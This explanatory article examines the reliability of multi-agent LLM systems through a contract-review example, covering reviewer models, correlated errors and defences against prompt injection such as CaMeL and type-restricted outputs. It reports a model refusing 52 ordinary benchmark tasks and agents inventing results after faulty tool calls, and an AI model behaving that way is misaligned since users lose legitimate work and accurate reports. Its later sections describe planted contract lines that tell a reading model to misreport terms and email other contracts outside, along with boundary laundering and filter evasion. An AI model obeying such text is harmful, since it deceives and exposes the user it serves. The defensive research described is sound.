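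For secondary calls, these results favour reporting the kind of failure, which the software running the subagent will often know. The primary agent's history should also keep the failed call. The software should advise a retry only when repetition is safe, because a subagent that failed after booking a flight could book a second one. Putting the error message in a user message is dangerous if a hostile document influenced it, because text there carries more authority than text in a tool result.

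### One wrong argument in the first tool call

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured the combined effect of noticing and repairing. The agents answered questions and performed tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In some runs, the software intercepted the first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value. For example, when the agent asked for the weather in London, the tool looked up Manchester and returned that result to the agent.

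Gurram ran the same model on the same task once with this change and once without it. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of the wrong argument from the difficulty of the task. Gurram collected 1,085 pairs from seven models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A program recomputed the correct results from the simulated tools and checked each run against them.

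The wrong argument raised the error rate from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. Of the 516 pairs in which the unmodified run was right, the modified run was wrong in 286, or 55.4 per cent. In another 47 pairs, the unmodified run was wrong and the modified run was right, so some of the changes in both directions are ordinary variation between runs. The total also includes many runs in which the agent made no working tool call, so there was nothing to corrupt. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, ran no tool in 165 of its 175 modified runs. Where every call in the modified run executed without an error, 186 of 277 right results became wrong, or 67.1 per cent.

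In 157 of the 286 failures, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. Most of the others ended with an incomplete task, a refusal or an invented result. If all the agents that still succeeded after a clean call had noticed and repaired the error, dr would be about 0.33. With p = 0.10 and f = 0, this gives a 0.067 probability of error per contract and a 6 per cent chance that the whole list is right. dr may be lower, because Gurram reports that agents rarely noticed the wrong result and repeated the call correctly.

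A wrong answer from a second model differs from this in several ways. The simulated tool worked correctly but received the wrong question, so the error was more like a bad request than a misread contract. The agent's history still contained the argument it had intended, so a result that named Manchester would have revealed the error. A false answer about contract 17 has the right contract number and may quote a real clause. Repeating the call reliably fixed the error in the experiment, but a second model may misread the same clause again. Newer models may notice more than these seven did, and the experiment's software hid the required format of tool arguments, which caused additional failures. The 55.4 per cent figure is therefore evidence that agents often build on wrong results, but it is not an estimate for secondary calls.

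The measured increase in errors also depended on the scoring method. It was 22.0 points by recomputation, but only 2.5 by majority vote of three language models judging the same pairs. The judges compared each answer with a reference text such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't contain the right temperature. A primary agent that reads "Yes, 30 days' notice" without the contract similarly lacks the information to check the answer. To estimate d and r, a developer needs contracts whose right answers are already known.

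### Corrupting a subagent's answer directly

The most direct test would replace a real subagent's correct answer with a plausible wrong one and compare the primary agent's final output in the two cases. No published experiment appears to have done exactly this. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) includes such a replacement, but for tool outputs.

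*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude models a chain of arithmetic steps and used the prompt to introduce different kinds of failure, including conflicting outputs from subagents. When a tool failed visibly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the calculation itself and succeeded in all 30 runs. When subagent outputs conflicted, it succeeded in none, and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 10 per cent. Retrying did not help, because the conflict was still in the prompt. In a separate test, a system that could restore a trusted earlier state seemed to contain the errors, but most of the gain came from being told which state to trust.

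Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the complete failures resulted partly from the experiment's design, since a wrong number in an arithmetic chain makes every later number wrong. They also describe an earlier study, MAS-FIRE, which introduced 15 kinds of fault into multi-agent systems but did not measure how many later steps each fault affected.

Agents can also discard correct answers. Chen and colleagues cite a result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in which at least one agent was right 95.5 per cent of the time but the combined system was right only 87.4 per cent. Some of the discarded answers may have been lucky guesses that the system had no good reason to prefer, but f and h are probably still not zero in practice.

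### How far a wrong answer travels

In Chen and colleagues' chains, an error from conflicting outputs at the first stage corrupted every later stage, however long the chain was. Errors spread less easily in the contract review, because the answer for contract 18 doesn't depend on the answer for contract 17. A false "yes" stays a single wrong entry unless the primary agent uses it for something else.

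*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how an orchestrator can spread such an error by sending a false premise to all its workers. The orchestrator may stop a mistake from spreading if it compares their answers with independent evidence. If the subagent for contract 3 wrongly reports that a master agreement sets a 30-day notice period for every supplier, and the primary agent adds this to the remaining requests, 37 more answers may be wrong. These answers will seem to confirm one another, although they all rest on the same misreading.

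The primary agent can also introduce an error when it summarises correct answers. A subagent might report, "Yes, if the company pays a fee of $8,000," and the primary agent might enter only "yes" in its table. When the user later asks for termination letters, the agent will probably work from the table. It is safer to include the qualifications in the entry, for example "yes, subject to an $8,000 fee; clause 14.2 checked; page 12 not read". The agent that drafts the letters can then exclude the contract because of the fee, or have someone read page 12 first.

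## Using a second model to check the first

Suppose the primary agent has filled in all 40 entries, and a few may be wrong. It could ask another model to check them before anybody drafts a termination letter. In the error formula for returned answers, catching wrong answers lowers the error rate, but rejecting right answers can raise it, because the primary agent may replace them with wrong ones. A reviewer also helps little if it misreads the same contracts as the model it checks.

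### The case for a fresh context

After a model concludes that the company can leave contract 17, its context still contains that conclusion and the reasoning behind it. If the user asks it to check the conclusion, it may repeat the reasoning. A reviewer that has never seen the reasoning can't be anchored by it, which would mean starting from the earlier conclusion and adjusting too little.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this idea. In its method, a model writes a draft, writes questions to check the draft's facts, answers them, and then revises the draft. In one example, a draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, the model answered Chicago and left her out of the final list.

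The researchers compared several versions of the third step. In the "joint" version, the model wrote the questions and answers in a single prompt that also contained the draft. In the "factored" version, the software put each question in its own prompt, without the draft. The model was Llama 65B, which had no search tool. On an automated measure of factual accuracy in biographies, its drafts scored 55.9, the joint version 60.8 and the factored version 63.7. Adding a step that explicitly compared each answer with the draft helped more than hiding the draft had, raising the score to 71.4.

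On the list questions, only about 17 per cent of the names in the drafts were correct, yet the model correctly answered about 70 per cent of the individual questions about those names. This difference is why asking again can work. In the version that did best on these lists, revision cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

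All the answers still came from the model's own memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the method may confirm a wrong answer if it has no external data. A model that has learned a false fact will probably repeat it when given a fresh prompt.

More recently, in *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write software repairs and rate how likely each one was to be correct, then ran the real tests. The chance that a randomly chosen repair that passed its tests had a higher rating than one that failed was 0.99 when the model rated the repair in a new conversation, 0.92 in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 in the same response. Guessing would give 0.5. Rating in the same conversation raised the ratings of failing repairs most. The bias nearly disappeared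 when another model had written the repair, and telling a model in a fresh prompt that it was the author did not alone produce the bias.

A subagent's answer reaches the primary agent as a tool result, so the primary agent may judge it more fairly than its own work. Khullar and colleagues did not test this. The advantage could disappear once the primary agent restates the answer in its own words, for example in the table of contracts.

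### Fresh and same-session reviews

Rating a repair is easier than finding unknown errors in a document. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested error-finding on 30 texts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. For instance, one program for counting business days treated Saturdays as working days.

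Opus 4.6 also did the reviewing, under four conditions. Song ran each condition three times.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished text | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Subagent | The original request and the finished text | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
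| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Precision (P) is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall (R) is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A reviewer that flags every line has perfect recall but very low precision, so its F1 is low. (The F1 values in the table differ slightly from what this formula gives for the averages beside them, because Song computed F1 for each review and then averaged the results.) All four scores are low, partly because the scoring counted as false alarms any real errors that nobody had planted.

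The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. That claim rested on the first of the three runs, the only one in which the fresh session came first. The revised version compares averages over the runs and corrects for multiple comparisons. Only the difference between the fresh session and the second same-session review remains significant, with a p-value of 0.004. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.) The p-value is 0.057 for the comparison with the subagent and 0.26 for the comparison with a single same-session review.

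These results depend on leaving out one run of the same-session review. In that run, 92 per cent of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited output from the model. Including the run would make all three differences significant.

Even the surviving difference may not be due to anchoring. Song later published the prompts, and the one for the second same-session review told the model to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. This would tend to lower the review's score if the model left out errors it had already found. Many of the fresh-session reviews were also in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean. English might help the model reason, but the scoring software compared keywords with Korean descriptions, so it could have missed correct findings in English. The experiment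 gives some reason to run a second review in a fresh session, but it doesn't show that a fresh review is better than asking the original model to check its work once.

### A reviewer from another developer

A fresh context removes the earlier reasoning, but a copy of the same model still has the same training. In a sequel, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song gave the same 30 texts to models from other developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash.

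The main comparison allowed two reviews per text. One fresh Opus review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 errors in common. Together they found 85, or 56.7 per cent. Two fresh Opus reviews together found 64, or 42.7 per cent. The difference is statistically significant, but each figure is the highest for its type of pair among the combinations of runs that Song tried. Mixed pairs ranged from 44.7 to 56.7 per cent and pairs of Opus reviews from 30.0 to 42.7 per cent.

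As Song acknowledges, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a stronger one. A single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Opus reviews together, so the mixed pair may have done well because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not because the two models miss different errors. Two GPT-5.4 reviews are a fairer comparison. On the 29 texts where no call failed, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance.

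Other results suggest that both matter. Two Opus reviews shared an average of 52 per cent of their combined findings, compared with 46 per cent for an Opus review and a GPT-5.4 review. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer, scored an F1 of 24.0 per cent when it saw the original request and 27.0 per cent when it did not, no better than Opus reviewing its own work. The outside reviewers all did better than Opus on the tutorials, while a fresh Opus review scored highest on code. Song did not test these differences for significance.

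The share of errors found also does not account for false alarms. A fresh Opus review produced about three findings per text that matched no planted error, and a second review adds more. Some of the outside reviewers' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, such as reporting that a real feature of the other developer's product did not exist. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 percentage points, from 56.7 to 58.0 per cent.

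Both papers are preprints by a single author. The sequel excludes the same doubtful run and another 14 calls that failed. It also reuses the earlier Opus reviews, for which no raw output survives. It therefore doesn't independently confirm the first paper.

### What a rejection leads to

Finding an error is useful only if something then corrects it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked what happened after a reviewer rejected a solution. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Every reviewer saw the same 100 solutions and accepted or rejected each one with a written critique. Gemini then revised each rejected solution once.

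The reviewers were Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

| Result | Gemini reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy (52% without review) | 58% | 64% | 52% |

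Gemini detected 85 per cent of its own errors, more than either other reviewer, but it also rejected 35 per cent of its correct answers. Only the 12-point gain from gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant. The difference between 58 and 64 per cent was not, so the study doesn't establish that the outside reviewer was better overall.

Self-review did little damage only because Gemini kept its answer after most of the bad critiques. Of the 18 right answers that the review rejected, Gemini repeated 15 and changed three to wrong ones. In one of those three, the reviewer used a mistaken argument about the geometry of triangles to reject a correct count of 17 circles, and Gemini changed its answer to 7. If Gemini had changed all 18 to wrong answers, its final accuracy would have been 43 per cent, worse than with no review. A developer who sees only the three spoiled answers might think the reviewer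 was fairly safe.

Llama accepted nearly every solution, sometimes fluently endorsing a wrong one. Its reviews doubled the number of tokens without changing a single final answer. It is easy to mistake a reviewer that always approves for one that checked the work and found no errors.

The study used only one kind of problem, with numerical answers, and reviewers saw at most the last 2,000 characters of each solution. About 16 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's reviews broke off at the provider's tokens-per-minute limit and counted as acceptances, which can only have reduced the number of errors it caught. With only one capable outside reviewer, Tanveer can't tell whether gpt-oss-20b did well because it came from another family or because it was better at judging mathematics.

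*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a much broader study, also favours reviewers from other families. It tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured each reviewer's "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked those of other families. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more readily one accepted the other's mistakes. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, whereas Gemini in Tanveer's experiment was too quick to reject its own, so a developer can't assume that self-review will always be too lenient.

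In Tanveer's figures, self-review has a higher verifier gain than the outside review, at 31 points against 19, even though the outside review led to the better final score. Gemini accepted 41 of its own answers, of which 34 (83 per cent) were right. The outside reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, accepted 72, of which 51 (71 per cent) were right. The two measures favour different reviewers because the verifier gain assumes that the system discards rejected answers and tries again, whereas Tanveer had the same model revise them.

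For the contract review, the best reviewer therefore depends on who handles its rejections. If a lawyer rereads every rejected contract, a strict reviewer is better, because a false rejection takes some of the lawyer's time but a missed error may do the company much more harm. On Tanveer's figures, the lawyer would reread 59 per cent of the answers after self-review, and 7 per cent would remain wrong. After the outside review, the lawyer would reread 28 per cent, and 21 per cent would remain wrong. If the primary agent revises the rejected answers itself, false rejections are more dangerous, so a reviewer that objects less often but is usually right is safer.

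### Devin Review

Cognition's coding product uses a fresh reviewer, called Devin Review. Yan reports that it finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes proposed by Devin, the company's coding agent. About 58 per cent of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors or security vulnerabilities. Devin fixes the bugs and the reviewer checks again, so most are gone before a person opens the changes. This sometimes takes several rounds, with the reviewer finding new bugs each time.

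Cognition found that this worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand. Yan gives two main reasons. After hours of work, the coding agent has a long context and may overlook details, while the reviewer starts with only the changes. The reviewer also hasn't seen the user's instructions, so it can question a decision the coding agent accepted because the user asked for it, such as an insecure way of storing data.

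The second reason has a drawback, because the reviewer may also object to things the user deliberately chose. Devin therefore filters the reviewer's findings using what the user has said. The primary agent in the contract review could do the same with the user's remark about exit fees.

Finding two bugs per set of changes suggests that the review is useful, but it is weak evidence that a fresh context helps. Cognition sells the product, and Yan doesn't report how many bugs the reviewer missed, how many of its findings were false, or how many bugs a reviewer with the full history would have found. Song's more modest results are a reason not to assume the advantage is large.

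### Why agreement can mislead

Taking the majority answer from several models can compensate for one unreliable reviewer, but it works well only if the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same option about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they chose the same option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

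A model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly models from the judge's own company.

The 60 per cent figure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, which matters more for a yes-or-no question because two models that both get such a question wrong necessarily agree.

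Suppose three models each have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging whether the company can leave a contract. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors are common to all three. In 5 per cent of contracts, perhaps those with an ambiguous clause, all three models are wrong. In the remaining 95 per cent, each model errs independently with probability q. Its total error rate is still 10 per cent, so

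0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, and q ≈ 0.053.

The chance that the majority is wrong is then

0.05 + 0.95 × (3q²(1 − q) + q³) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 per cent.

Over 40 contracts, that means an average of 4 wrong answers from one model, 1.1 from a vote with independent errors, and 2.3 from a vote with these shared errors. The vote still helps, but much less than it would if the errors were independent. Adding more models with the same shared errors can't bring the error rate below 5 per cent.

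Unanimous answers are even more misleading. With the shared errors, about one unanimous answer in 17 would be wrong, compared with about one in 730 if the errors were independent. A primary agent that skips further checks whenever all three models agree would miss every contract on which all three make the same mistake.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote cannot identify which model is right. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting because the researchers needed the answers to identify the best model. A developer could choose a model in a similar way by testing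 each candidate on a sample of contracts that a lawyer has already read.

### Choosing a reviewer and what to show it

Such a sample is also the best way to choose a reviewer. It should include some wrong answers, and the developer should count both the errors the reviewer catches and the right answers it rejects. A reviewer from another family is a sensible first candidate if it can do the task itself. Neither Song's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash nor Tanveer's for Llama support choosing a weak model just because it comes from a different family. If only one model is available, a fresh session costs little more than asking in the original session and avoids the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured.

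The reviewer should not see the first model's reasoning, which rules out a forked context such as the one behind Anthropic's advisor tool. Whether it should see the user's request is less clear. In Song's first experiment, the reviewer without the request scored higher, though not significantly, but the planted errors could be found from the text alone. A reviewer could not catch the false "yes" for contract 17 that way, because nothing in the contract shows that the user rules out exit fees. A reviewer of that entry needs the user's exact words and the contract with all its schedules.

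The reviewer usually shouldn't see the answer either. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that open questions worked better than yes-or-no ones, and that a model asked to confirm a statement tended to agree with it whether or not it was true. Instead of asking "Is it correct that the company can leave on 30 days' notice?", the primary agent could ask "If the company gives notice on 12 October 2026, when does the contract end, and what must the company pay?" Software can then compare the new date and amount with the old ones. If they differ, the primary agent or a lawyer should read the clause, rather than the agent just asking a third model to break the tie.

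A second independent reading of all 40 contracts would use another 800,000 tokens. Only the contracts marked "yes" lead to termination letters, so the primary agent can use fewer tokens by rechecking only those. It would then miss any contracts marked "no" that the company could have ended. That may be acceptable if a wrong letter would do more harm than a missed saving.

### When to use a test or a lookup instead

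Lu and colleagues found that reviewer models helped most with mathematics and logic, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, only requires looking at its rows, columns and boxes. To check a factual answer, a reviewer needs much the same knowledge as the model that gave it, so looking the fact up in a reliable source is better than asking a second model to answer from memory.

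For code, running the tests gives evidence that doesn't depend on any model's judgement, although tests can't reveal faults they don't cover. Ordinary software can also do part of the contract check. It can check the quotations and the list of files the subagent opened, recalculate the end date, and search every schedule for terms such as "exit fee" and "break costs", though the search would miss a fee with an unexpected name.

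These lookups take so little compute that they can run on every contract before any model reviews the answers. A reviewer can then concentrate on questions that need judgement, such as whether a later amendment replaces clause 14.2. For the unreadable page 12, the primary agent should ask the user for a better scan, because another model would receive the same illegible page.

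## Letting a second model read untrusted text

Most of the errors so far have been accidents, such as a forgotten remark, a misread clause or an illegible scan. But a supplier that wants to keep the company as a customer has a reason to cause an error. Suppose the last schedule of contract 17 contains a line in small print telling any AI model that reads the file to report that the company cannot leave before 2029. A second line tells the model to email the company's other contracts to an outside address.

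A lawyer would find the supplier's lines odd and would not act on them, but a language model may follow them because it receives the developer's instructions, the request and the contract as one stream of tokens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that no known method makes a model reliably follow instructions in one kind of text while treating another kind only as material to work on.

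### Why an ordinary secondary call does not stop it

If the subagent that reads contract 17 can only read files, it can't obey the second line, because it has no tool for sending email. It can still obey the first line and return "No, not before 2029", which would look to the primary agent like any other answer.

The subagent might also copy the second line into its answer, perhaps as a quotation or even as a warning. The line then enters the context of the primary agent, which can send email and reads the line as output from its own tool. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, warned that when models are chained this way, the output of a model that has read untrusted text may carry the planted instruction, or a modified version of it, to the next model.

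*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planted instructions succeed when agents call other agents as tools. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, messaging and travel services, and divided each service's tools among specialised subagents under an orchestrator. With no further defence, the attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of runs with GPT-4.1, 24.6 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5 per cent with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. The paper warns that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and testers who adapted their attacks have broken every frontier model they tried.

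The same problem affects filters that try to detect planted instructions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the PIGuard filter on an agent using GPT-4o-mini. The filter blocked all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but when the attacker could revise the text after seeing which attempts had worked, 28.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. Because a supplier needs only one version that works, the designs below assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model that reads it, and they limit what can happen next.

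### A privileged model and a quarantined model

Willison proposed an early design of this kind in 2023. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

To summarise contract 17, the privileged model asks the controller to open the file, and the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the real text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model can then have the controller show $VAR2 to the user, but never reads it itself. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, software can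 check that it returned one of them and pass that category to the privileged model.

He called his own solution "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse to use. It also has a flaw that he learned of two years later. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But a line planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the controller will send the document there, even though the plan hasn't changed.

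### CaMeL: a program written before anyone reads the contract

Debenedetti and colleagues identified this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and proposed a system to fix it called CaMeL, which keeps the two models but also records where every value came from.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send a standard termination letter to every supplier whose contract the company can end within 30 days without a fee. The privileged model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no contract. It writes a complete program in a restricted form of the language Python. In simplified form, the program might be:

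```
for contract in list_contracts():
    text = read_file(contract)
    terms = ask_quarantined_model(
        "If the company gives notice on 12 October 2026, when does "
        "this contract end, what must the company pay, and what is "
        "the supplier's email address?",
        text,
        fields = [end_date, exit_fee, address])
    if terms.end_date <= "11 November 2026" and terms.exit_fee == 0:
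        send_letter(to = terms.address, body = standard_letter)
```

An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, then runs the program. For contract 17 it takes these steps:

1. It reads the file and tags the text as coming from contract 17. CaMeL's designers call such tags capabilities. They record a value's source and who may read it.
2. It gives the question and the text to the quarantined model, which must return a date, a number and an email address.
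3. It puts the same tag on all three values and on anything the program computes from them.
4. Before it sends a letter, it checks a security policy, which is a rule somebody set in advance. A sensible policy here would allow letters only to addresses in the company's own supplier register and ask the user about any others.

The planted request for the other contracts now fails, because no step in the program sends them and the quarantined model can't add one. The letter's wording is also safe, because it doesn't come from the contract. If the file contains a false address, the address carries a tag showing that it came from untrusted text, so the interpreter asks the user before sending anything. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses a mathematical model of such systems to show that the injection can't change the subject or body of a similar message, and that the extracted address stays marked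 as untrusted.

The quarantined model has an easier job than the privileged one, so it can be smaller. Willison points out that it could even run on the user's own machine, in which case the company that provides the privileged model would never see the contracts.

A value can keep its trusted tag even when it depends on untrusted text. Suppose a program sets "may_send" to true and changes it to false only if the contract has an exit fee. If the quarantined model reports no fee, "may_send" stays true and can keep its trusted tag, although its value depended on the contract. Peters-Gill and colleagues confirm that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies and that their own extension inherits the problem. They attribute it to the implementation rather than the design, but it still affects companies using the current software.

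The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and a user who gets too many approval requests may start to approve everything.

### When protected agents call one another

CaMeL protects a single agent. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an attack succeeded even though every agent ran CaMeL. The user asked for feedback on two people's websites, to be sent over Slack. A web agent returned the full text of each page, including a planted instruction to send a link to someone called Alice. The orchestrator's privileged model never saw that text, but the program it wrote copied the text into the request to a Slack agent. The Slack agent's privileged model treats its request as coming from a trusted user, so it wrote a program that sent Alice the link. The final report to the user mentioned only the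 feedback.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that protecting each agent separately isn't enough in general. If a system has at least two agents and any tool that returns untrusted data, there is some user request for which that data ends up in an agent's instructions. The proof assumes only that users can ask for ordinary sequences of actions, such as looking something up and passing the result on. This happens in the contract review if the primary agent copies a finding about contract 3 into its later requests.

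The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the second agent's privileged model reads, and a set of named values, which only that agent's program can use. The interpreter refuses any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output. A letter-writing agent would therefore receive the instruction "Write to the supplier in the variable 'supplier'", without the supplier's text in it.

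The table shows the share of the 97 ordinary tasks that each model completed when there was no attack, with the share of attacks that succeeded in brackets. Each attack figure comes from 949 runs.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% (0.0%) | 73.2% (0.0%) | 66.0% (0.0%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% (1.5%) | 53.6% (0.0%) | 52.6% (0.0%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% (36.1%) | 38.1% (0.5%) | 24.7% (0.0%) |
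| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% (24.6%) | 42.3% (0.4%) | 26.8% (0.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% (2.1%) | 13.4% (0.0%) | 7.2% (0.0%) |

Running CaMeL on each agent cut the average attack success rate across the five models from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. About nine attacks in 4,745 runs got past the per-agent version, all using boundary laundering. The experiments ran without security policies, so they test only whether planted text can change which actions the agents take.

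Agents complete far fewer tasks with this protection. GPT-4.1 completed 76 of the 97 tasks without protection and 24 with multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the further drop from individual CaMeL to multi-CaMeL modest. It averages almost 9 percentage points on these figures, though it was only about 3 on AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. They also argue that stronger models cope better, and Fable 5's results support this. It refused 52 of the ordinary tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test, but on the other 45 its completion rate fell only from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent.

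Multi-CaMeL prevented no attacks that had previously worked against GPT-5.5, and the model completed 20 fewer of the 97 tasks. Multi-CaMeL would still protect the company from attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain, which matters more if the agent can send money or letters than if it only prepares a list.

Ilia Shumailov helped design CaMeL and co-wrote *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, but other researchers have found a similar pattern. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the original single-agent benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 but didn't stop every attack. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

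### Restricting what the quarantined model may return

CaMeL's privileged model never reads the quarantined model's answers, even a harmless "yes", so it can't change its plan in response. Other designs let the primary agent read the answer but restrict the form the answer can take.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six patterns, three of which use a separate model to read untrusted text. Two are Willison's dual-model pattern and CaMeL's method of writing a program first. The third, map-reduce, suits the contract review. A separate model reads each file and returns a value in a fixed form, then ordinary software or another model combines the values. In the paper's example, each model reports only whether a file is an invoice, and the agent then emails the invoices to the accounts department. A malicious file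 can cause the model reading it to mislabel it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system treats any other file. Similarly, the planted lines in contract 17 could spoil only that contract's entry.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) allow four types of value to reach the privileged agent: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, and a choice from a list the developer wrote. None of these can hold a sentence. If a field accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", planted text can only select one of the three, and a developer can work out in advance what the agent will do in each case. Lists of values also need a length limit, because twenty numbers from 0 to 25 can spell out a short instruction if the next model decodes them as letters.

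They tested this on three tasks:

| Task | Tasks completed, without and with the defence | Successful attacks, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product in an online shop | 21.8% and 22.4% | 31.7% and 0% |
| Arranging a meeting by email | 90.0% and 91.0% | 63.0% and 0% |
| Fixing bugs from written reports | 68.3% and 45.0% | 98.9% and 0% |

The first two tasks lost nothing because the agent needed only a few values. For each product review, the quarantined model returned two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for the review's relevance. For emails about a meeting, it returned time slots from a fixed list.

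A bug report is harder to reduce to numbers. The quarantined agent returned a category of bug, the numbers of the suspicious files and the lines to look at, but not the report's explanation. This agent could run commands, but the final repair took place in a clean copy of the code. With GPT-5.2, successful repairs fell from 123 to 81 out of 180. Jacob and colleagues reply that 45 per cent is still about what Claude Sonnet 3.7 achieves without the defence. That is a fairly weak justification for the drop, since a developer who has GPT-5.2 would compare it with GPT-5.2's own 68.3 per cent.

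### A value of the right type can be false

The supplier's first planted line instructed the reader to report that the company can't leave before 2029. In the CaMeL program, the quarantined model might follow that instruction and return 31 December 2029 as the end date. This passes the type check because it is a valid date. The program then compares it with 11 November 2026 and skips contract 17, as the privileged model wrote it to do for contracts that run that long. The program sends no letter and no policy applies, so the supplier gets what it wanted.

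A fixed return type stops text from acting as an instruction, but it doesn't ensure that the returned value is correct. The software can check that the field accepts the value, but it needs another source of information to check that the value is right. If clause 14.2 requires 30 days' notice and the quarantined model returns 90, the value passes the type check because it is a whole number.

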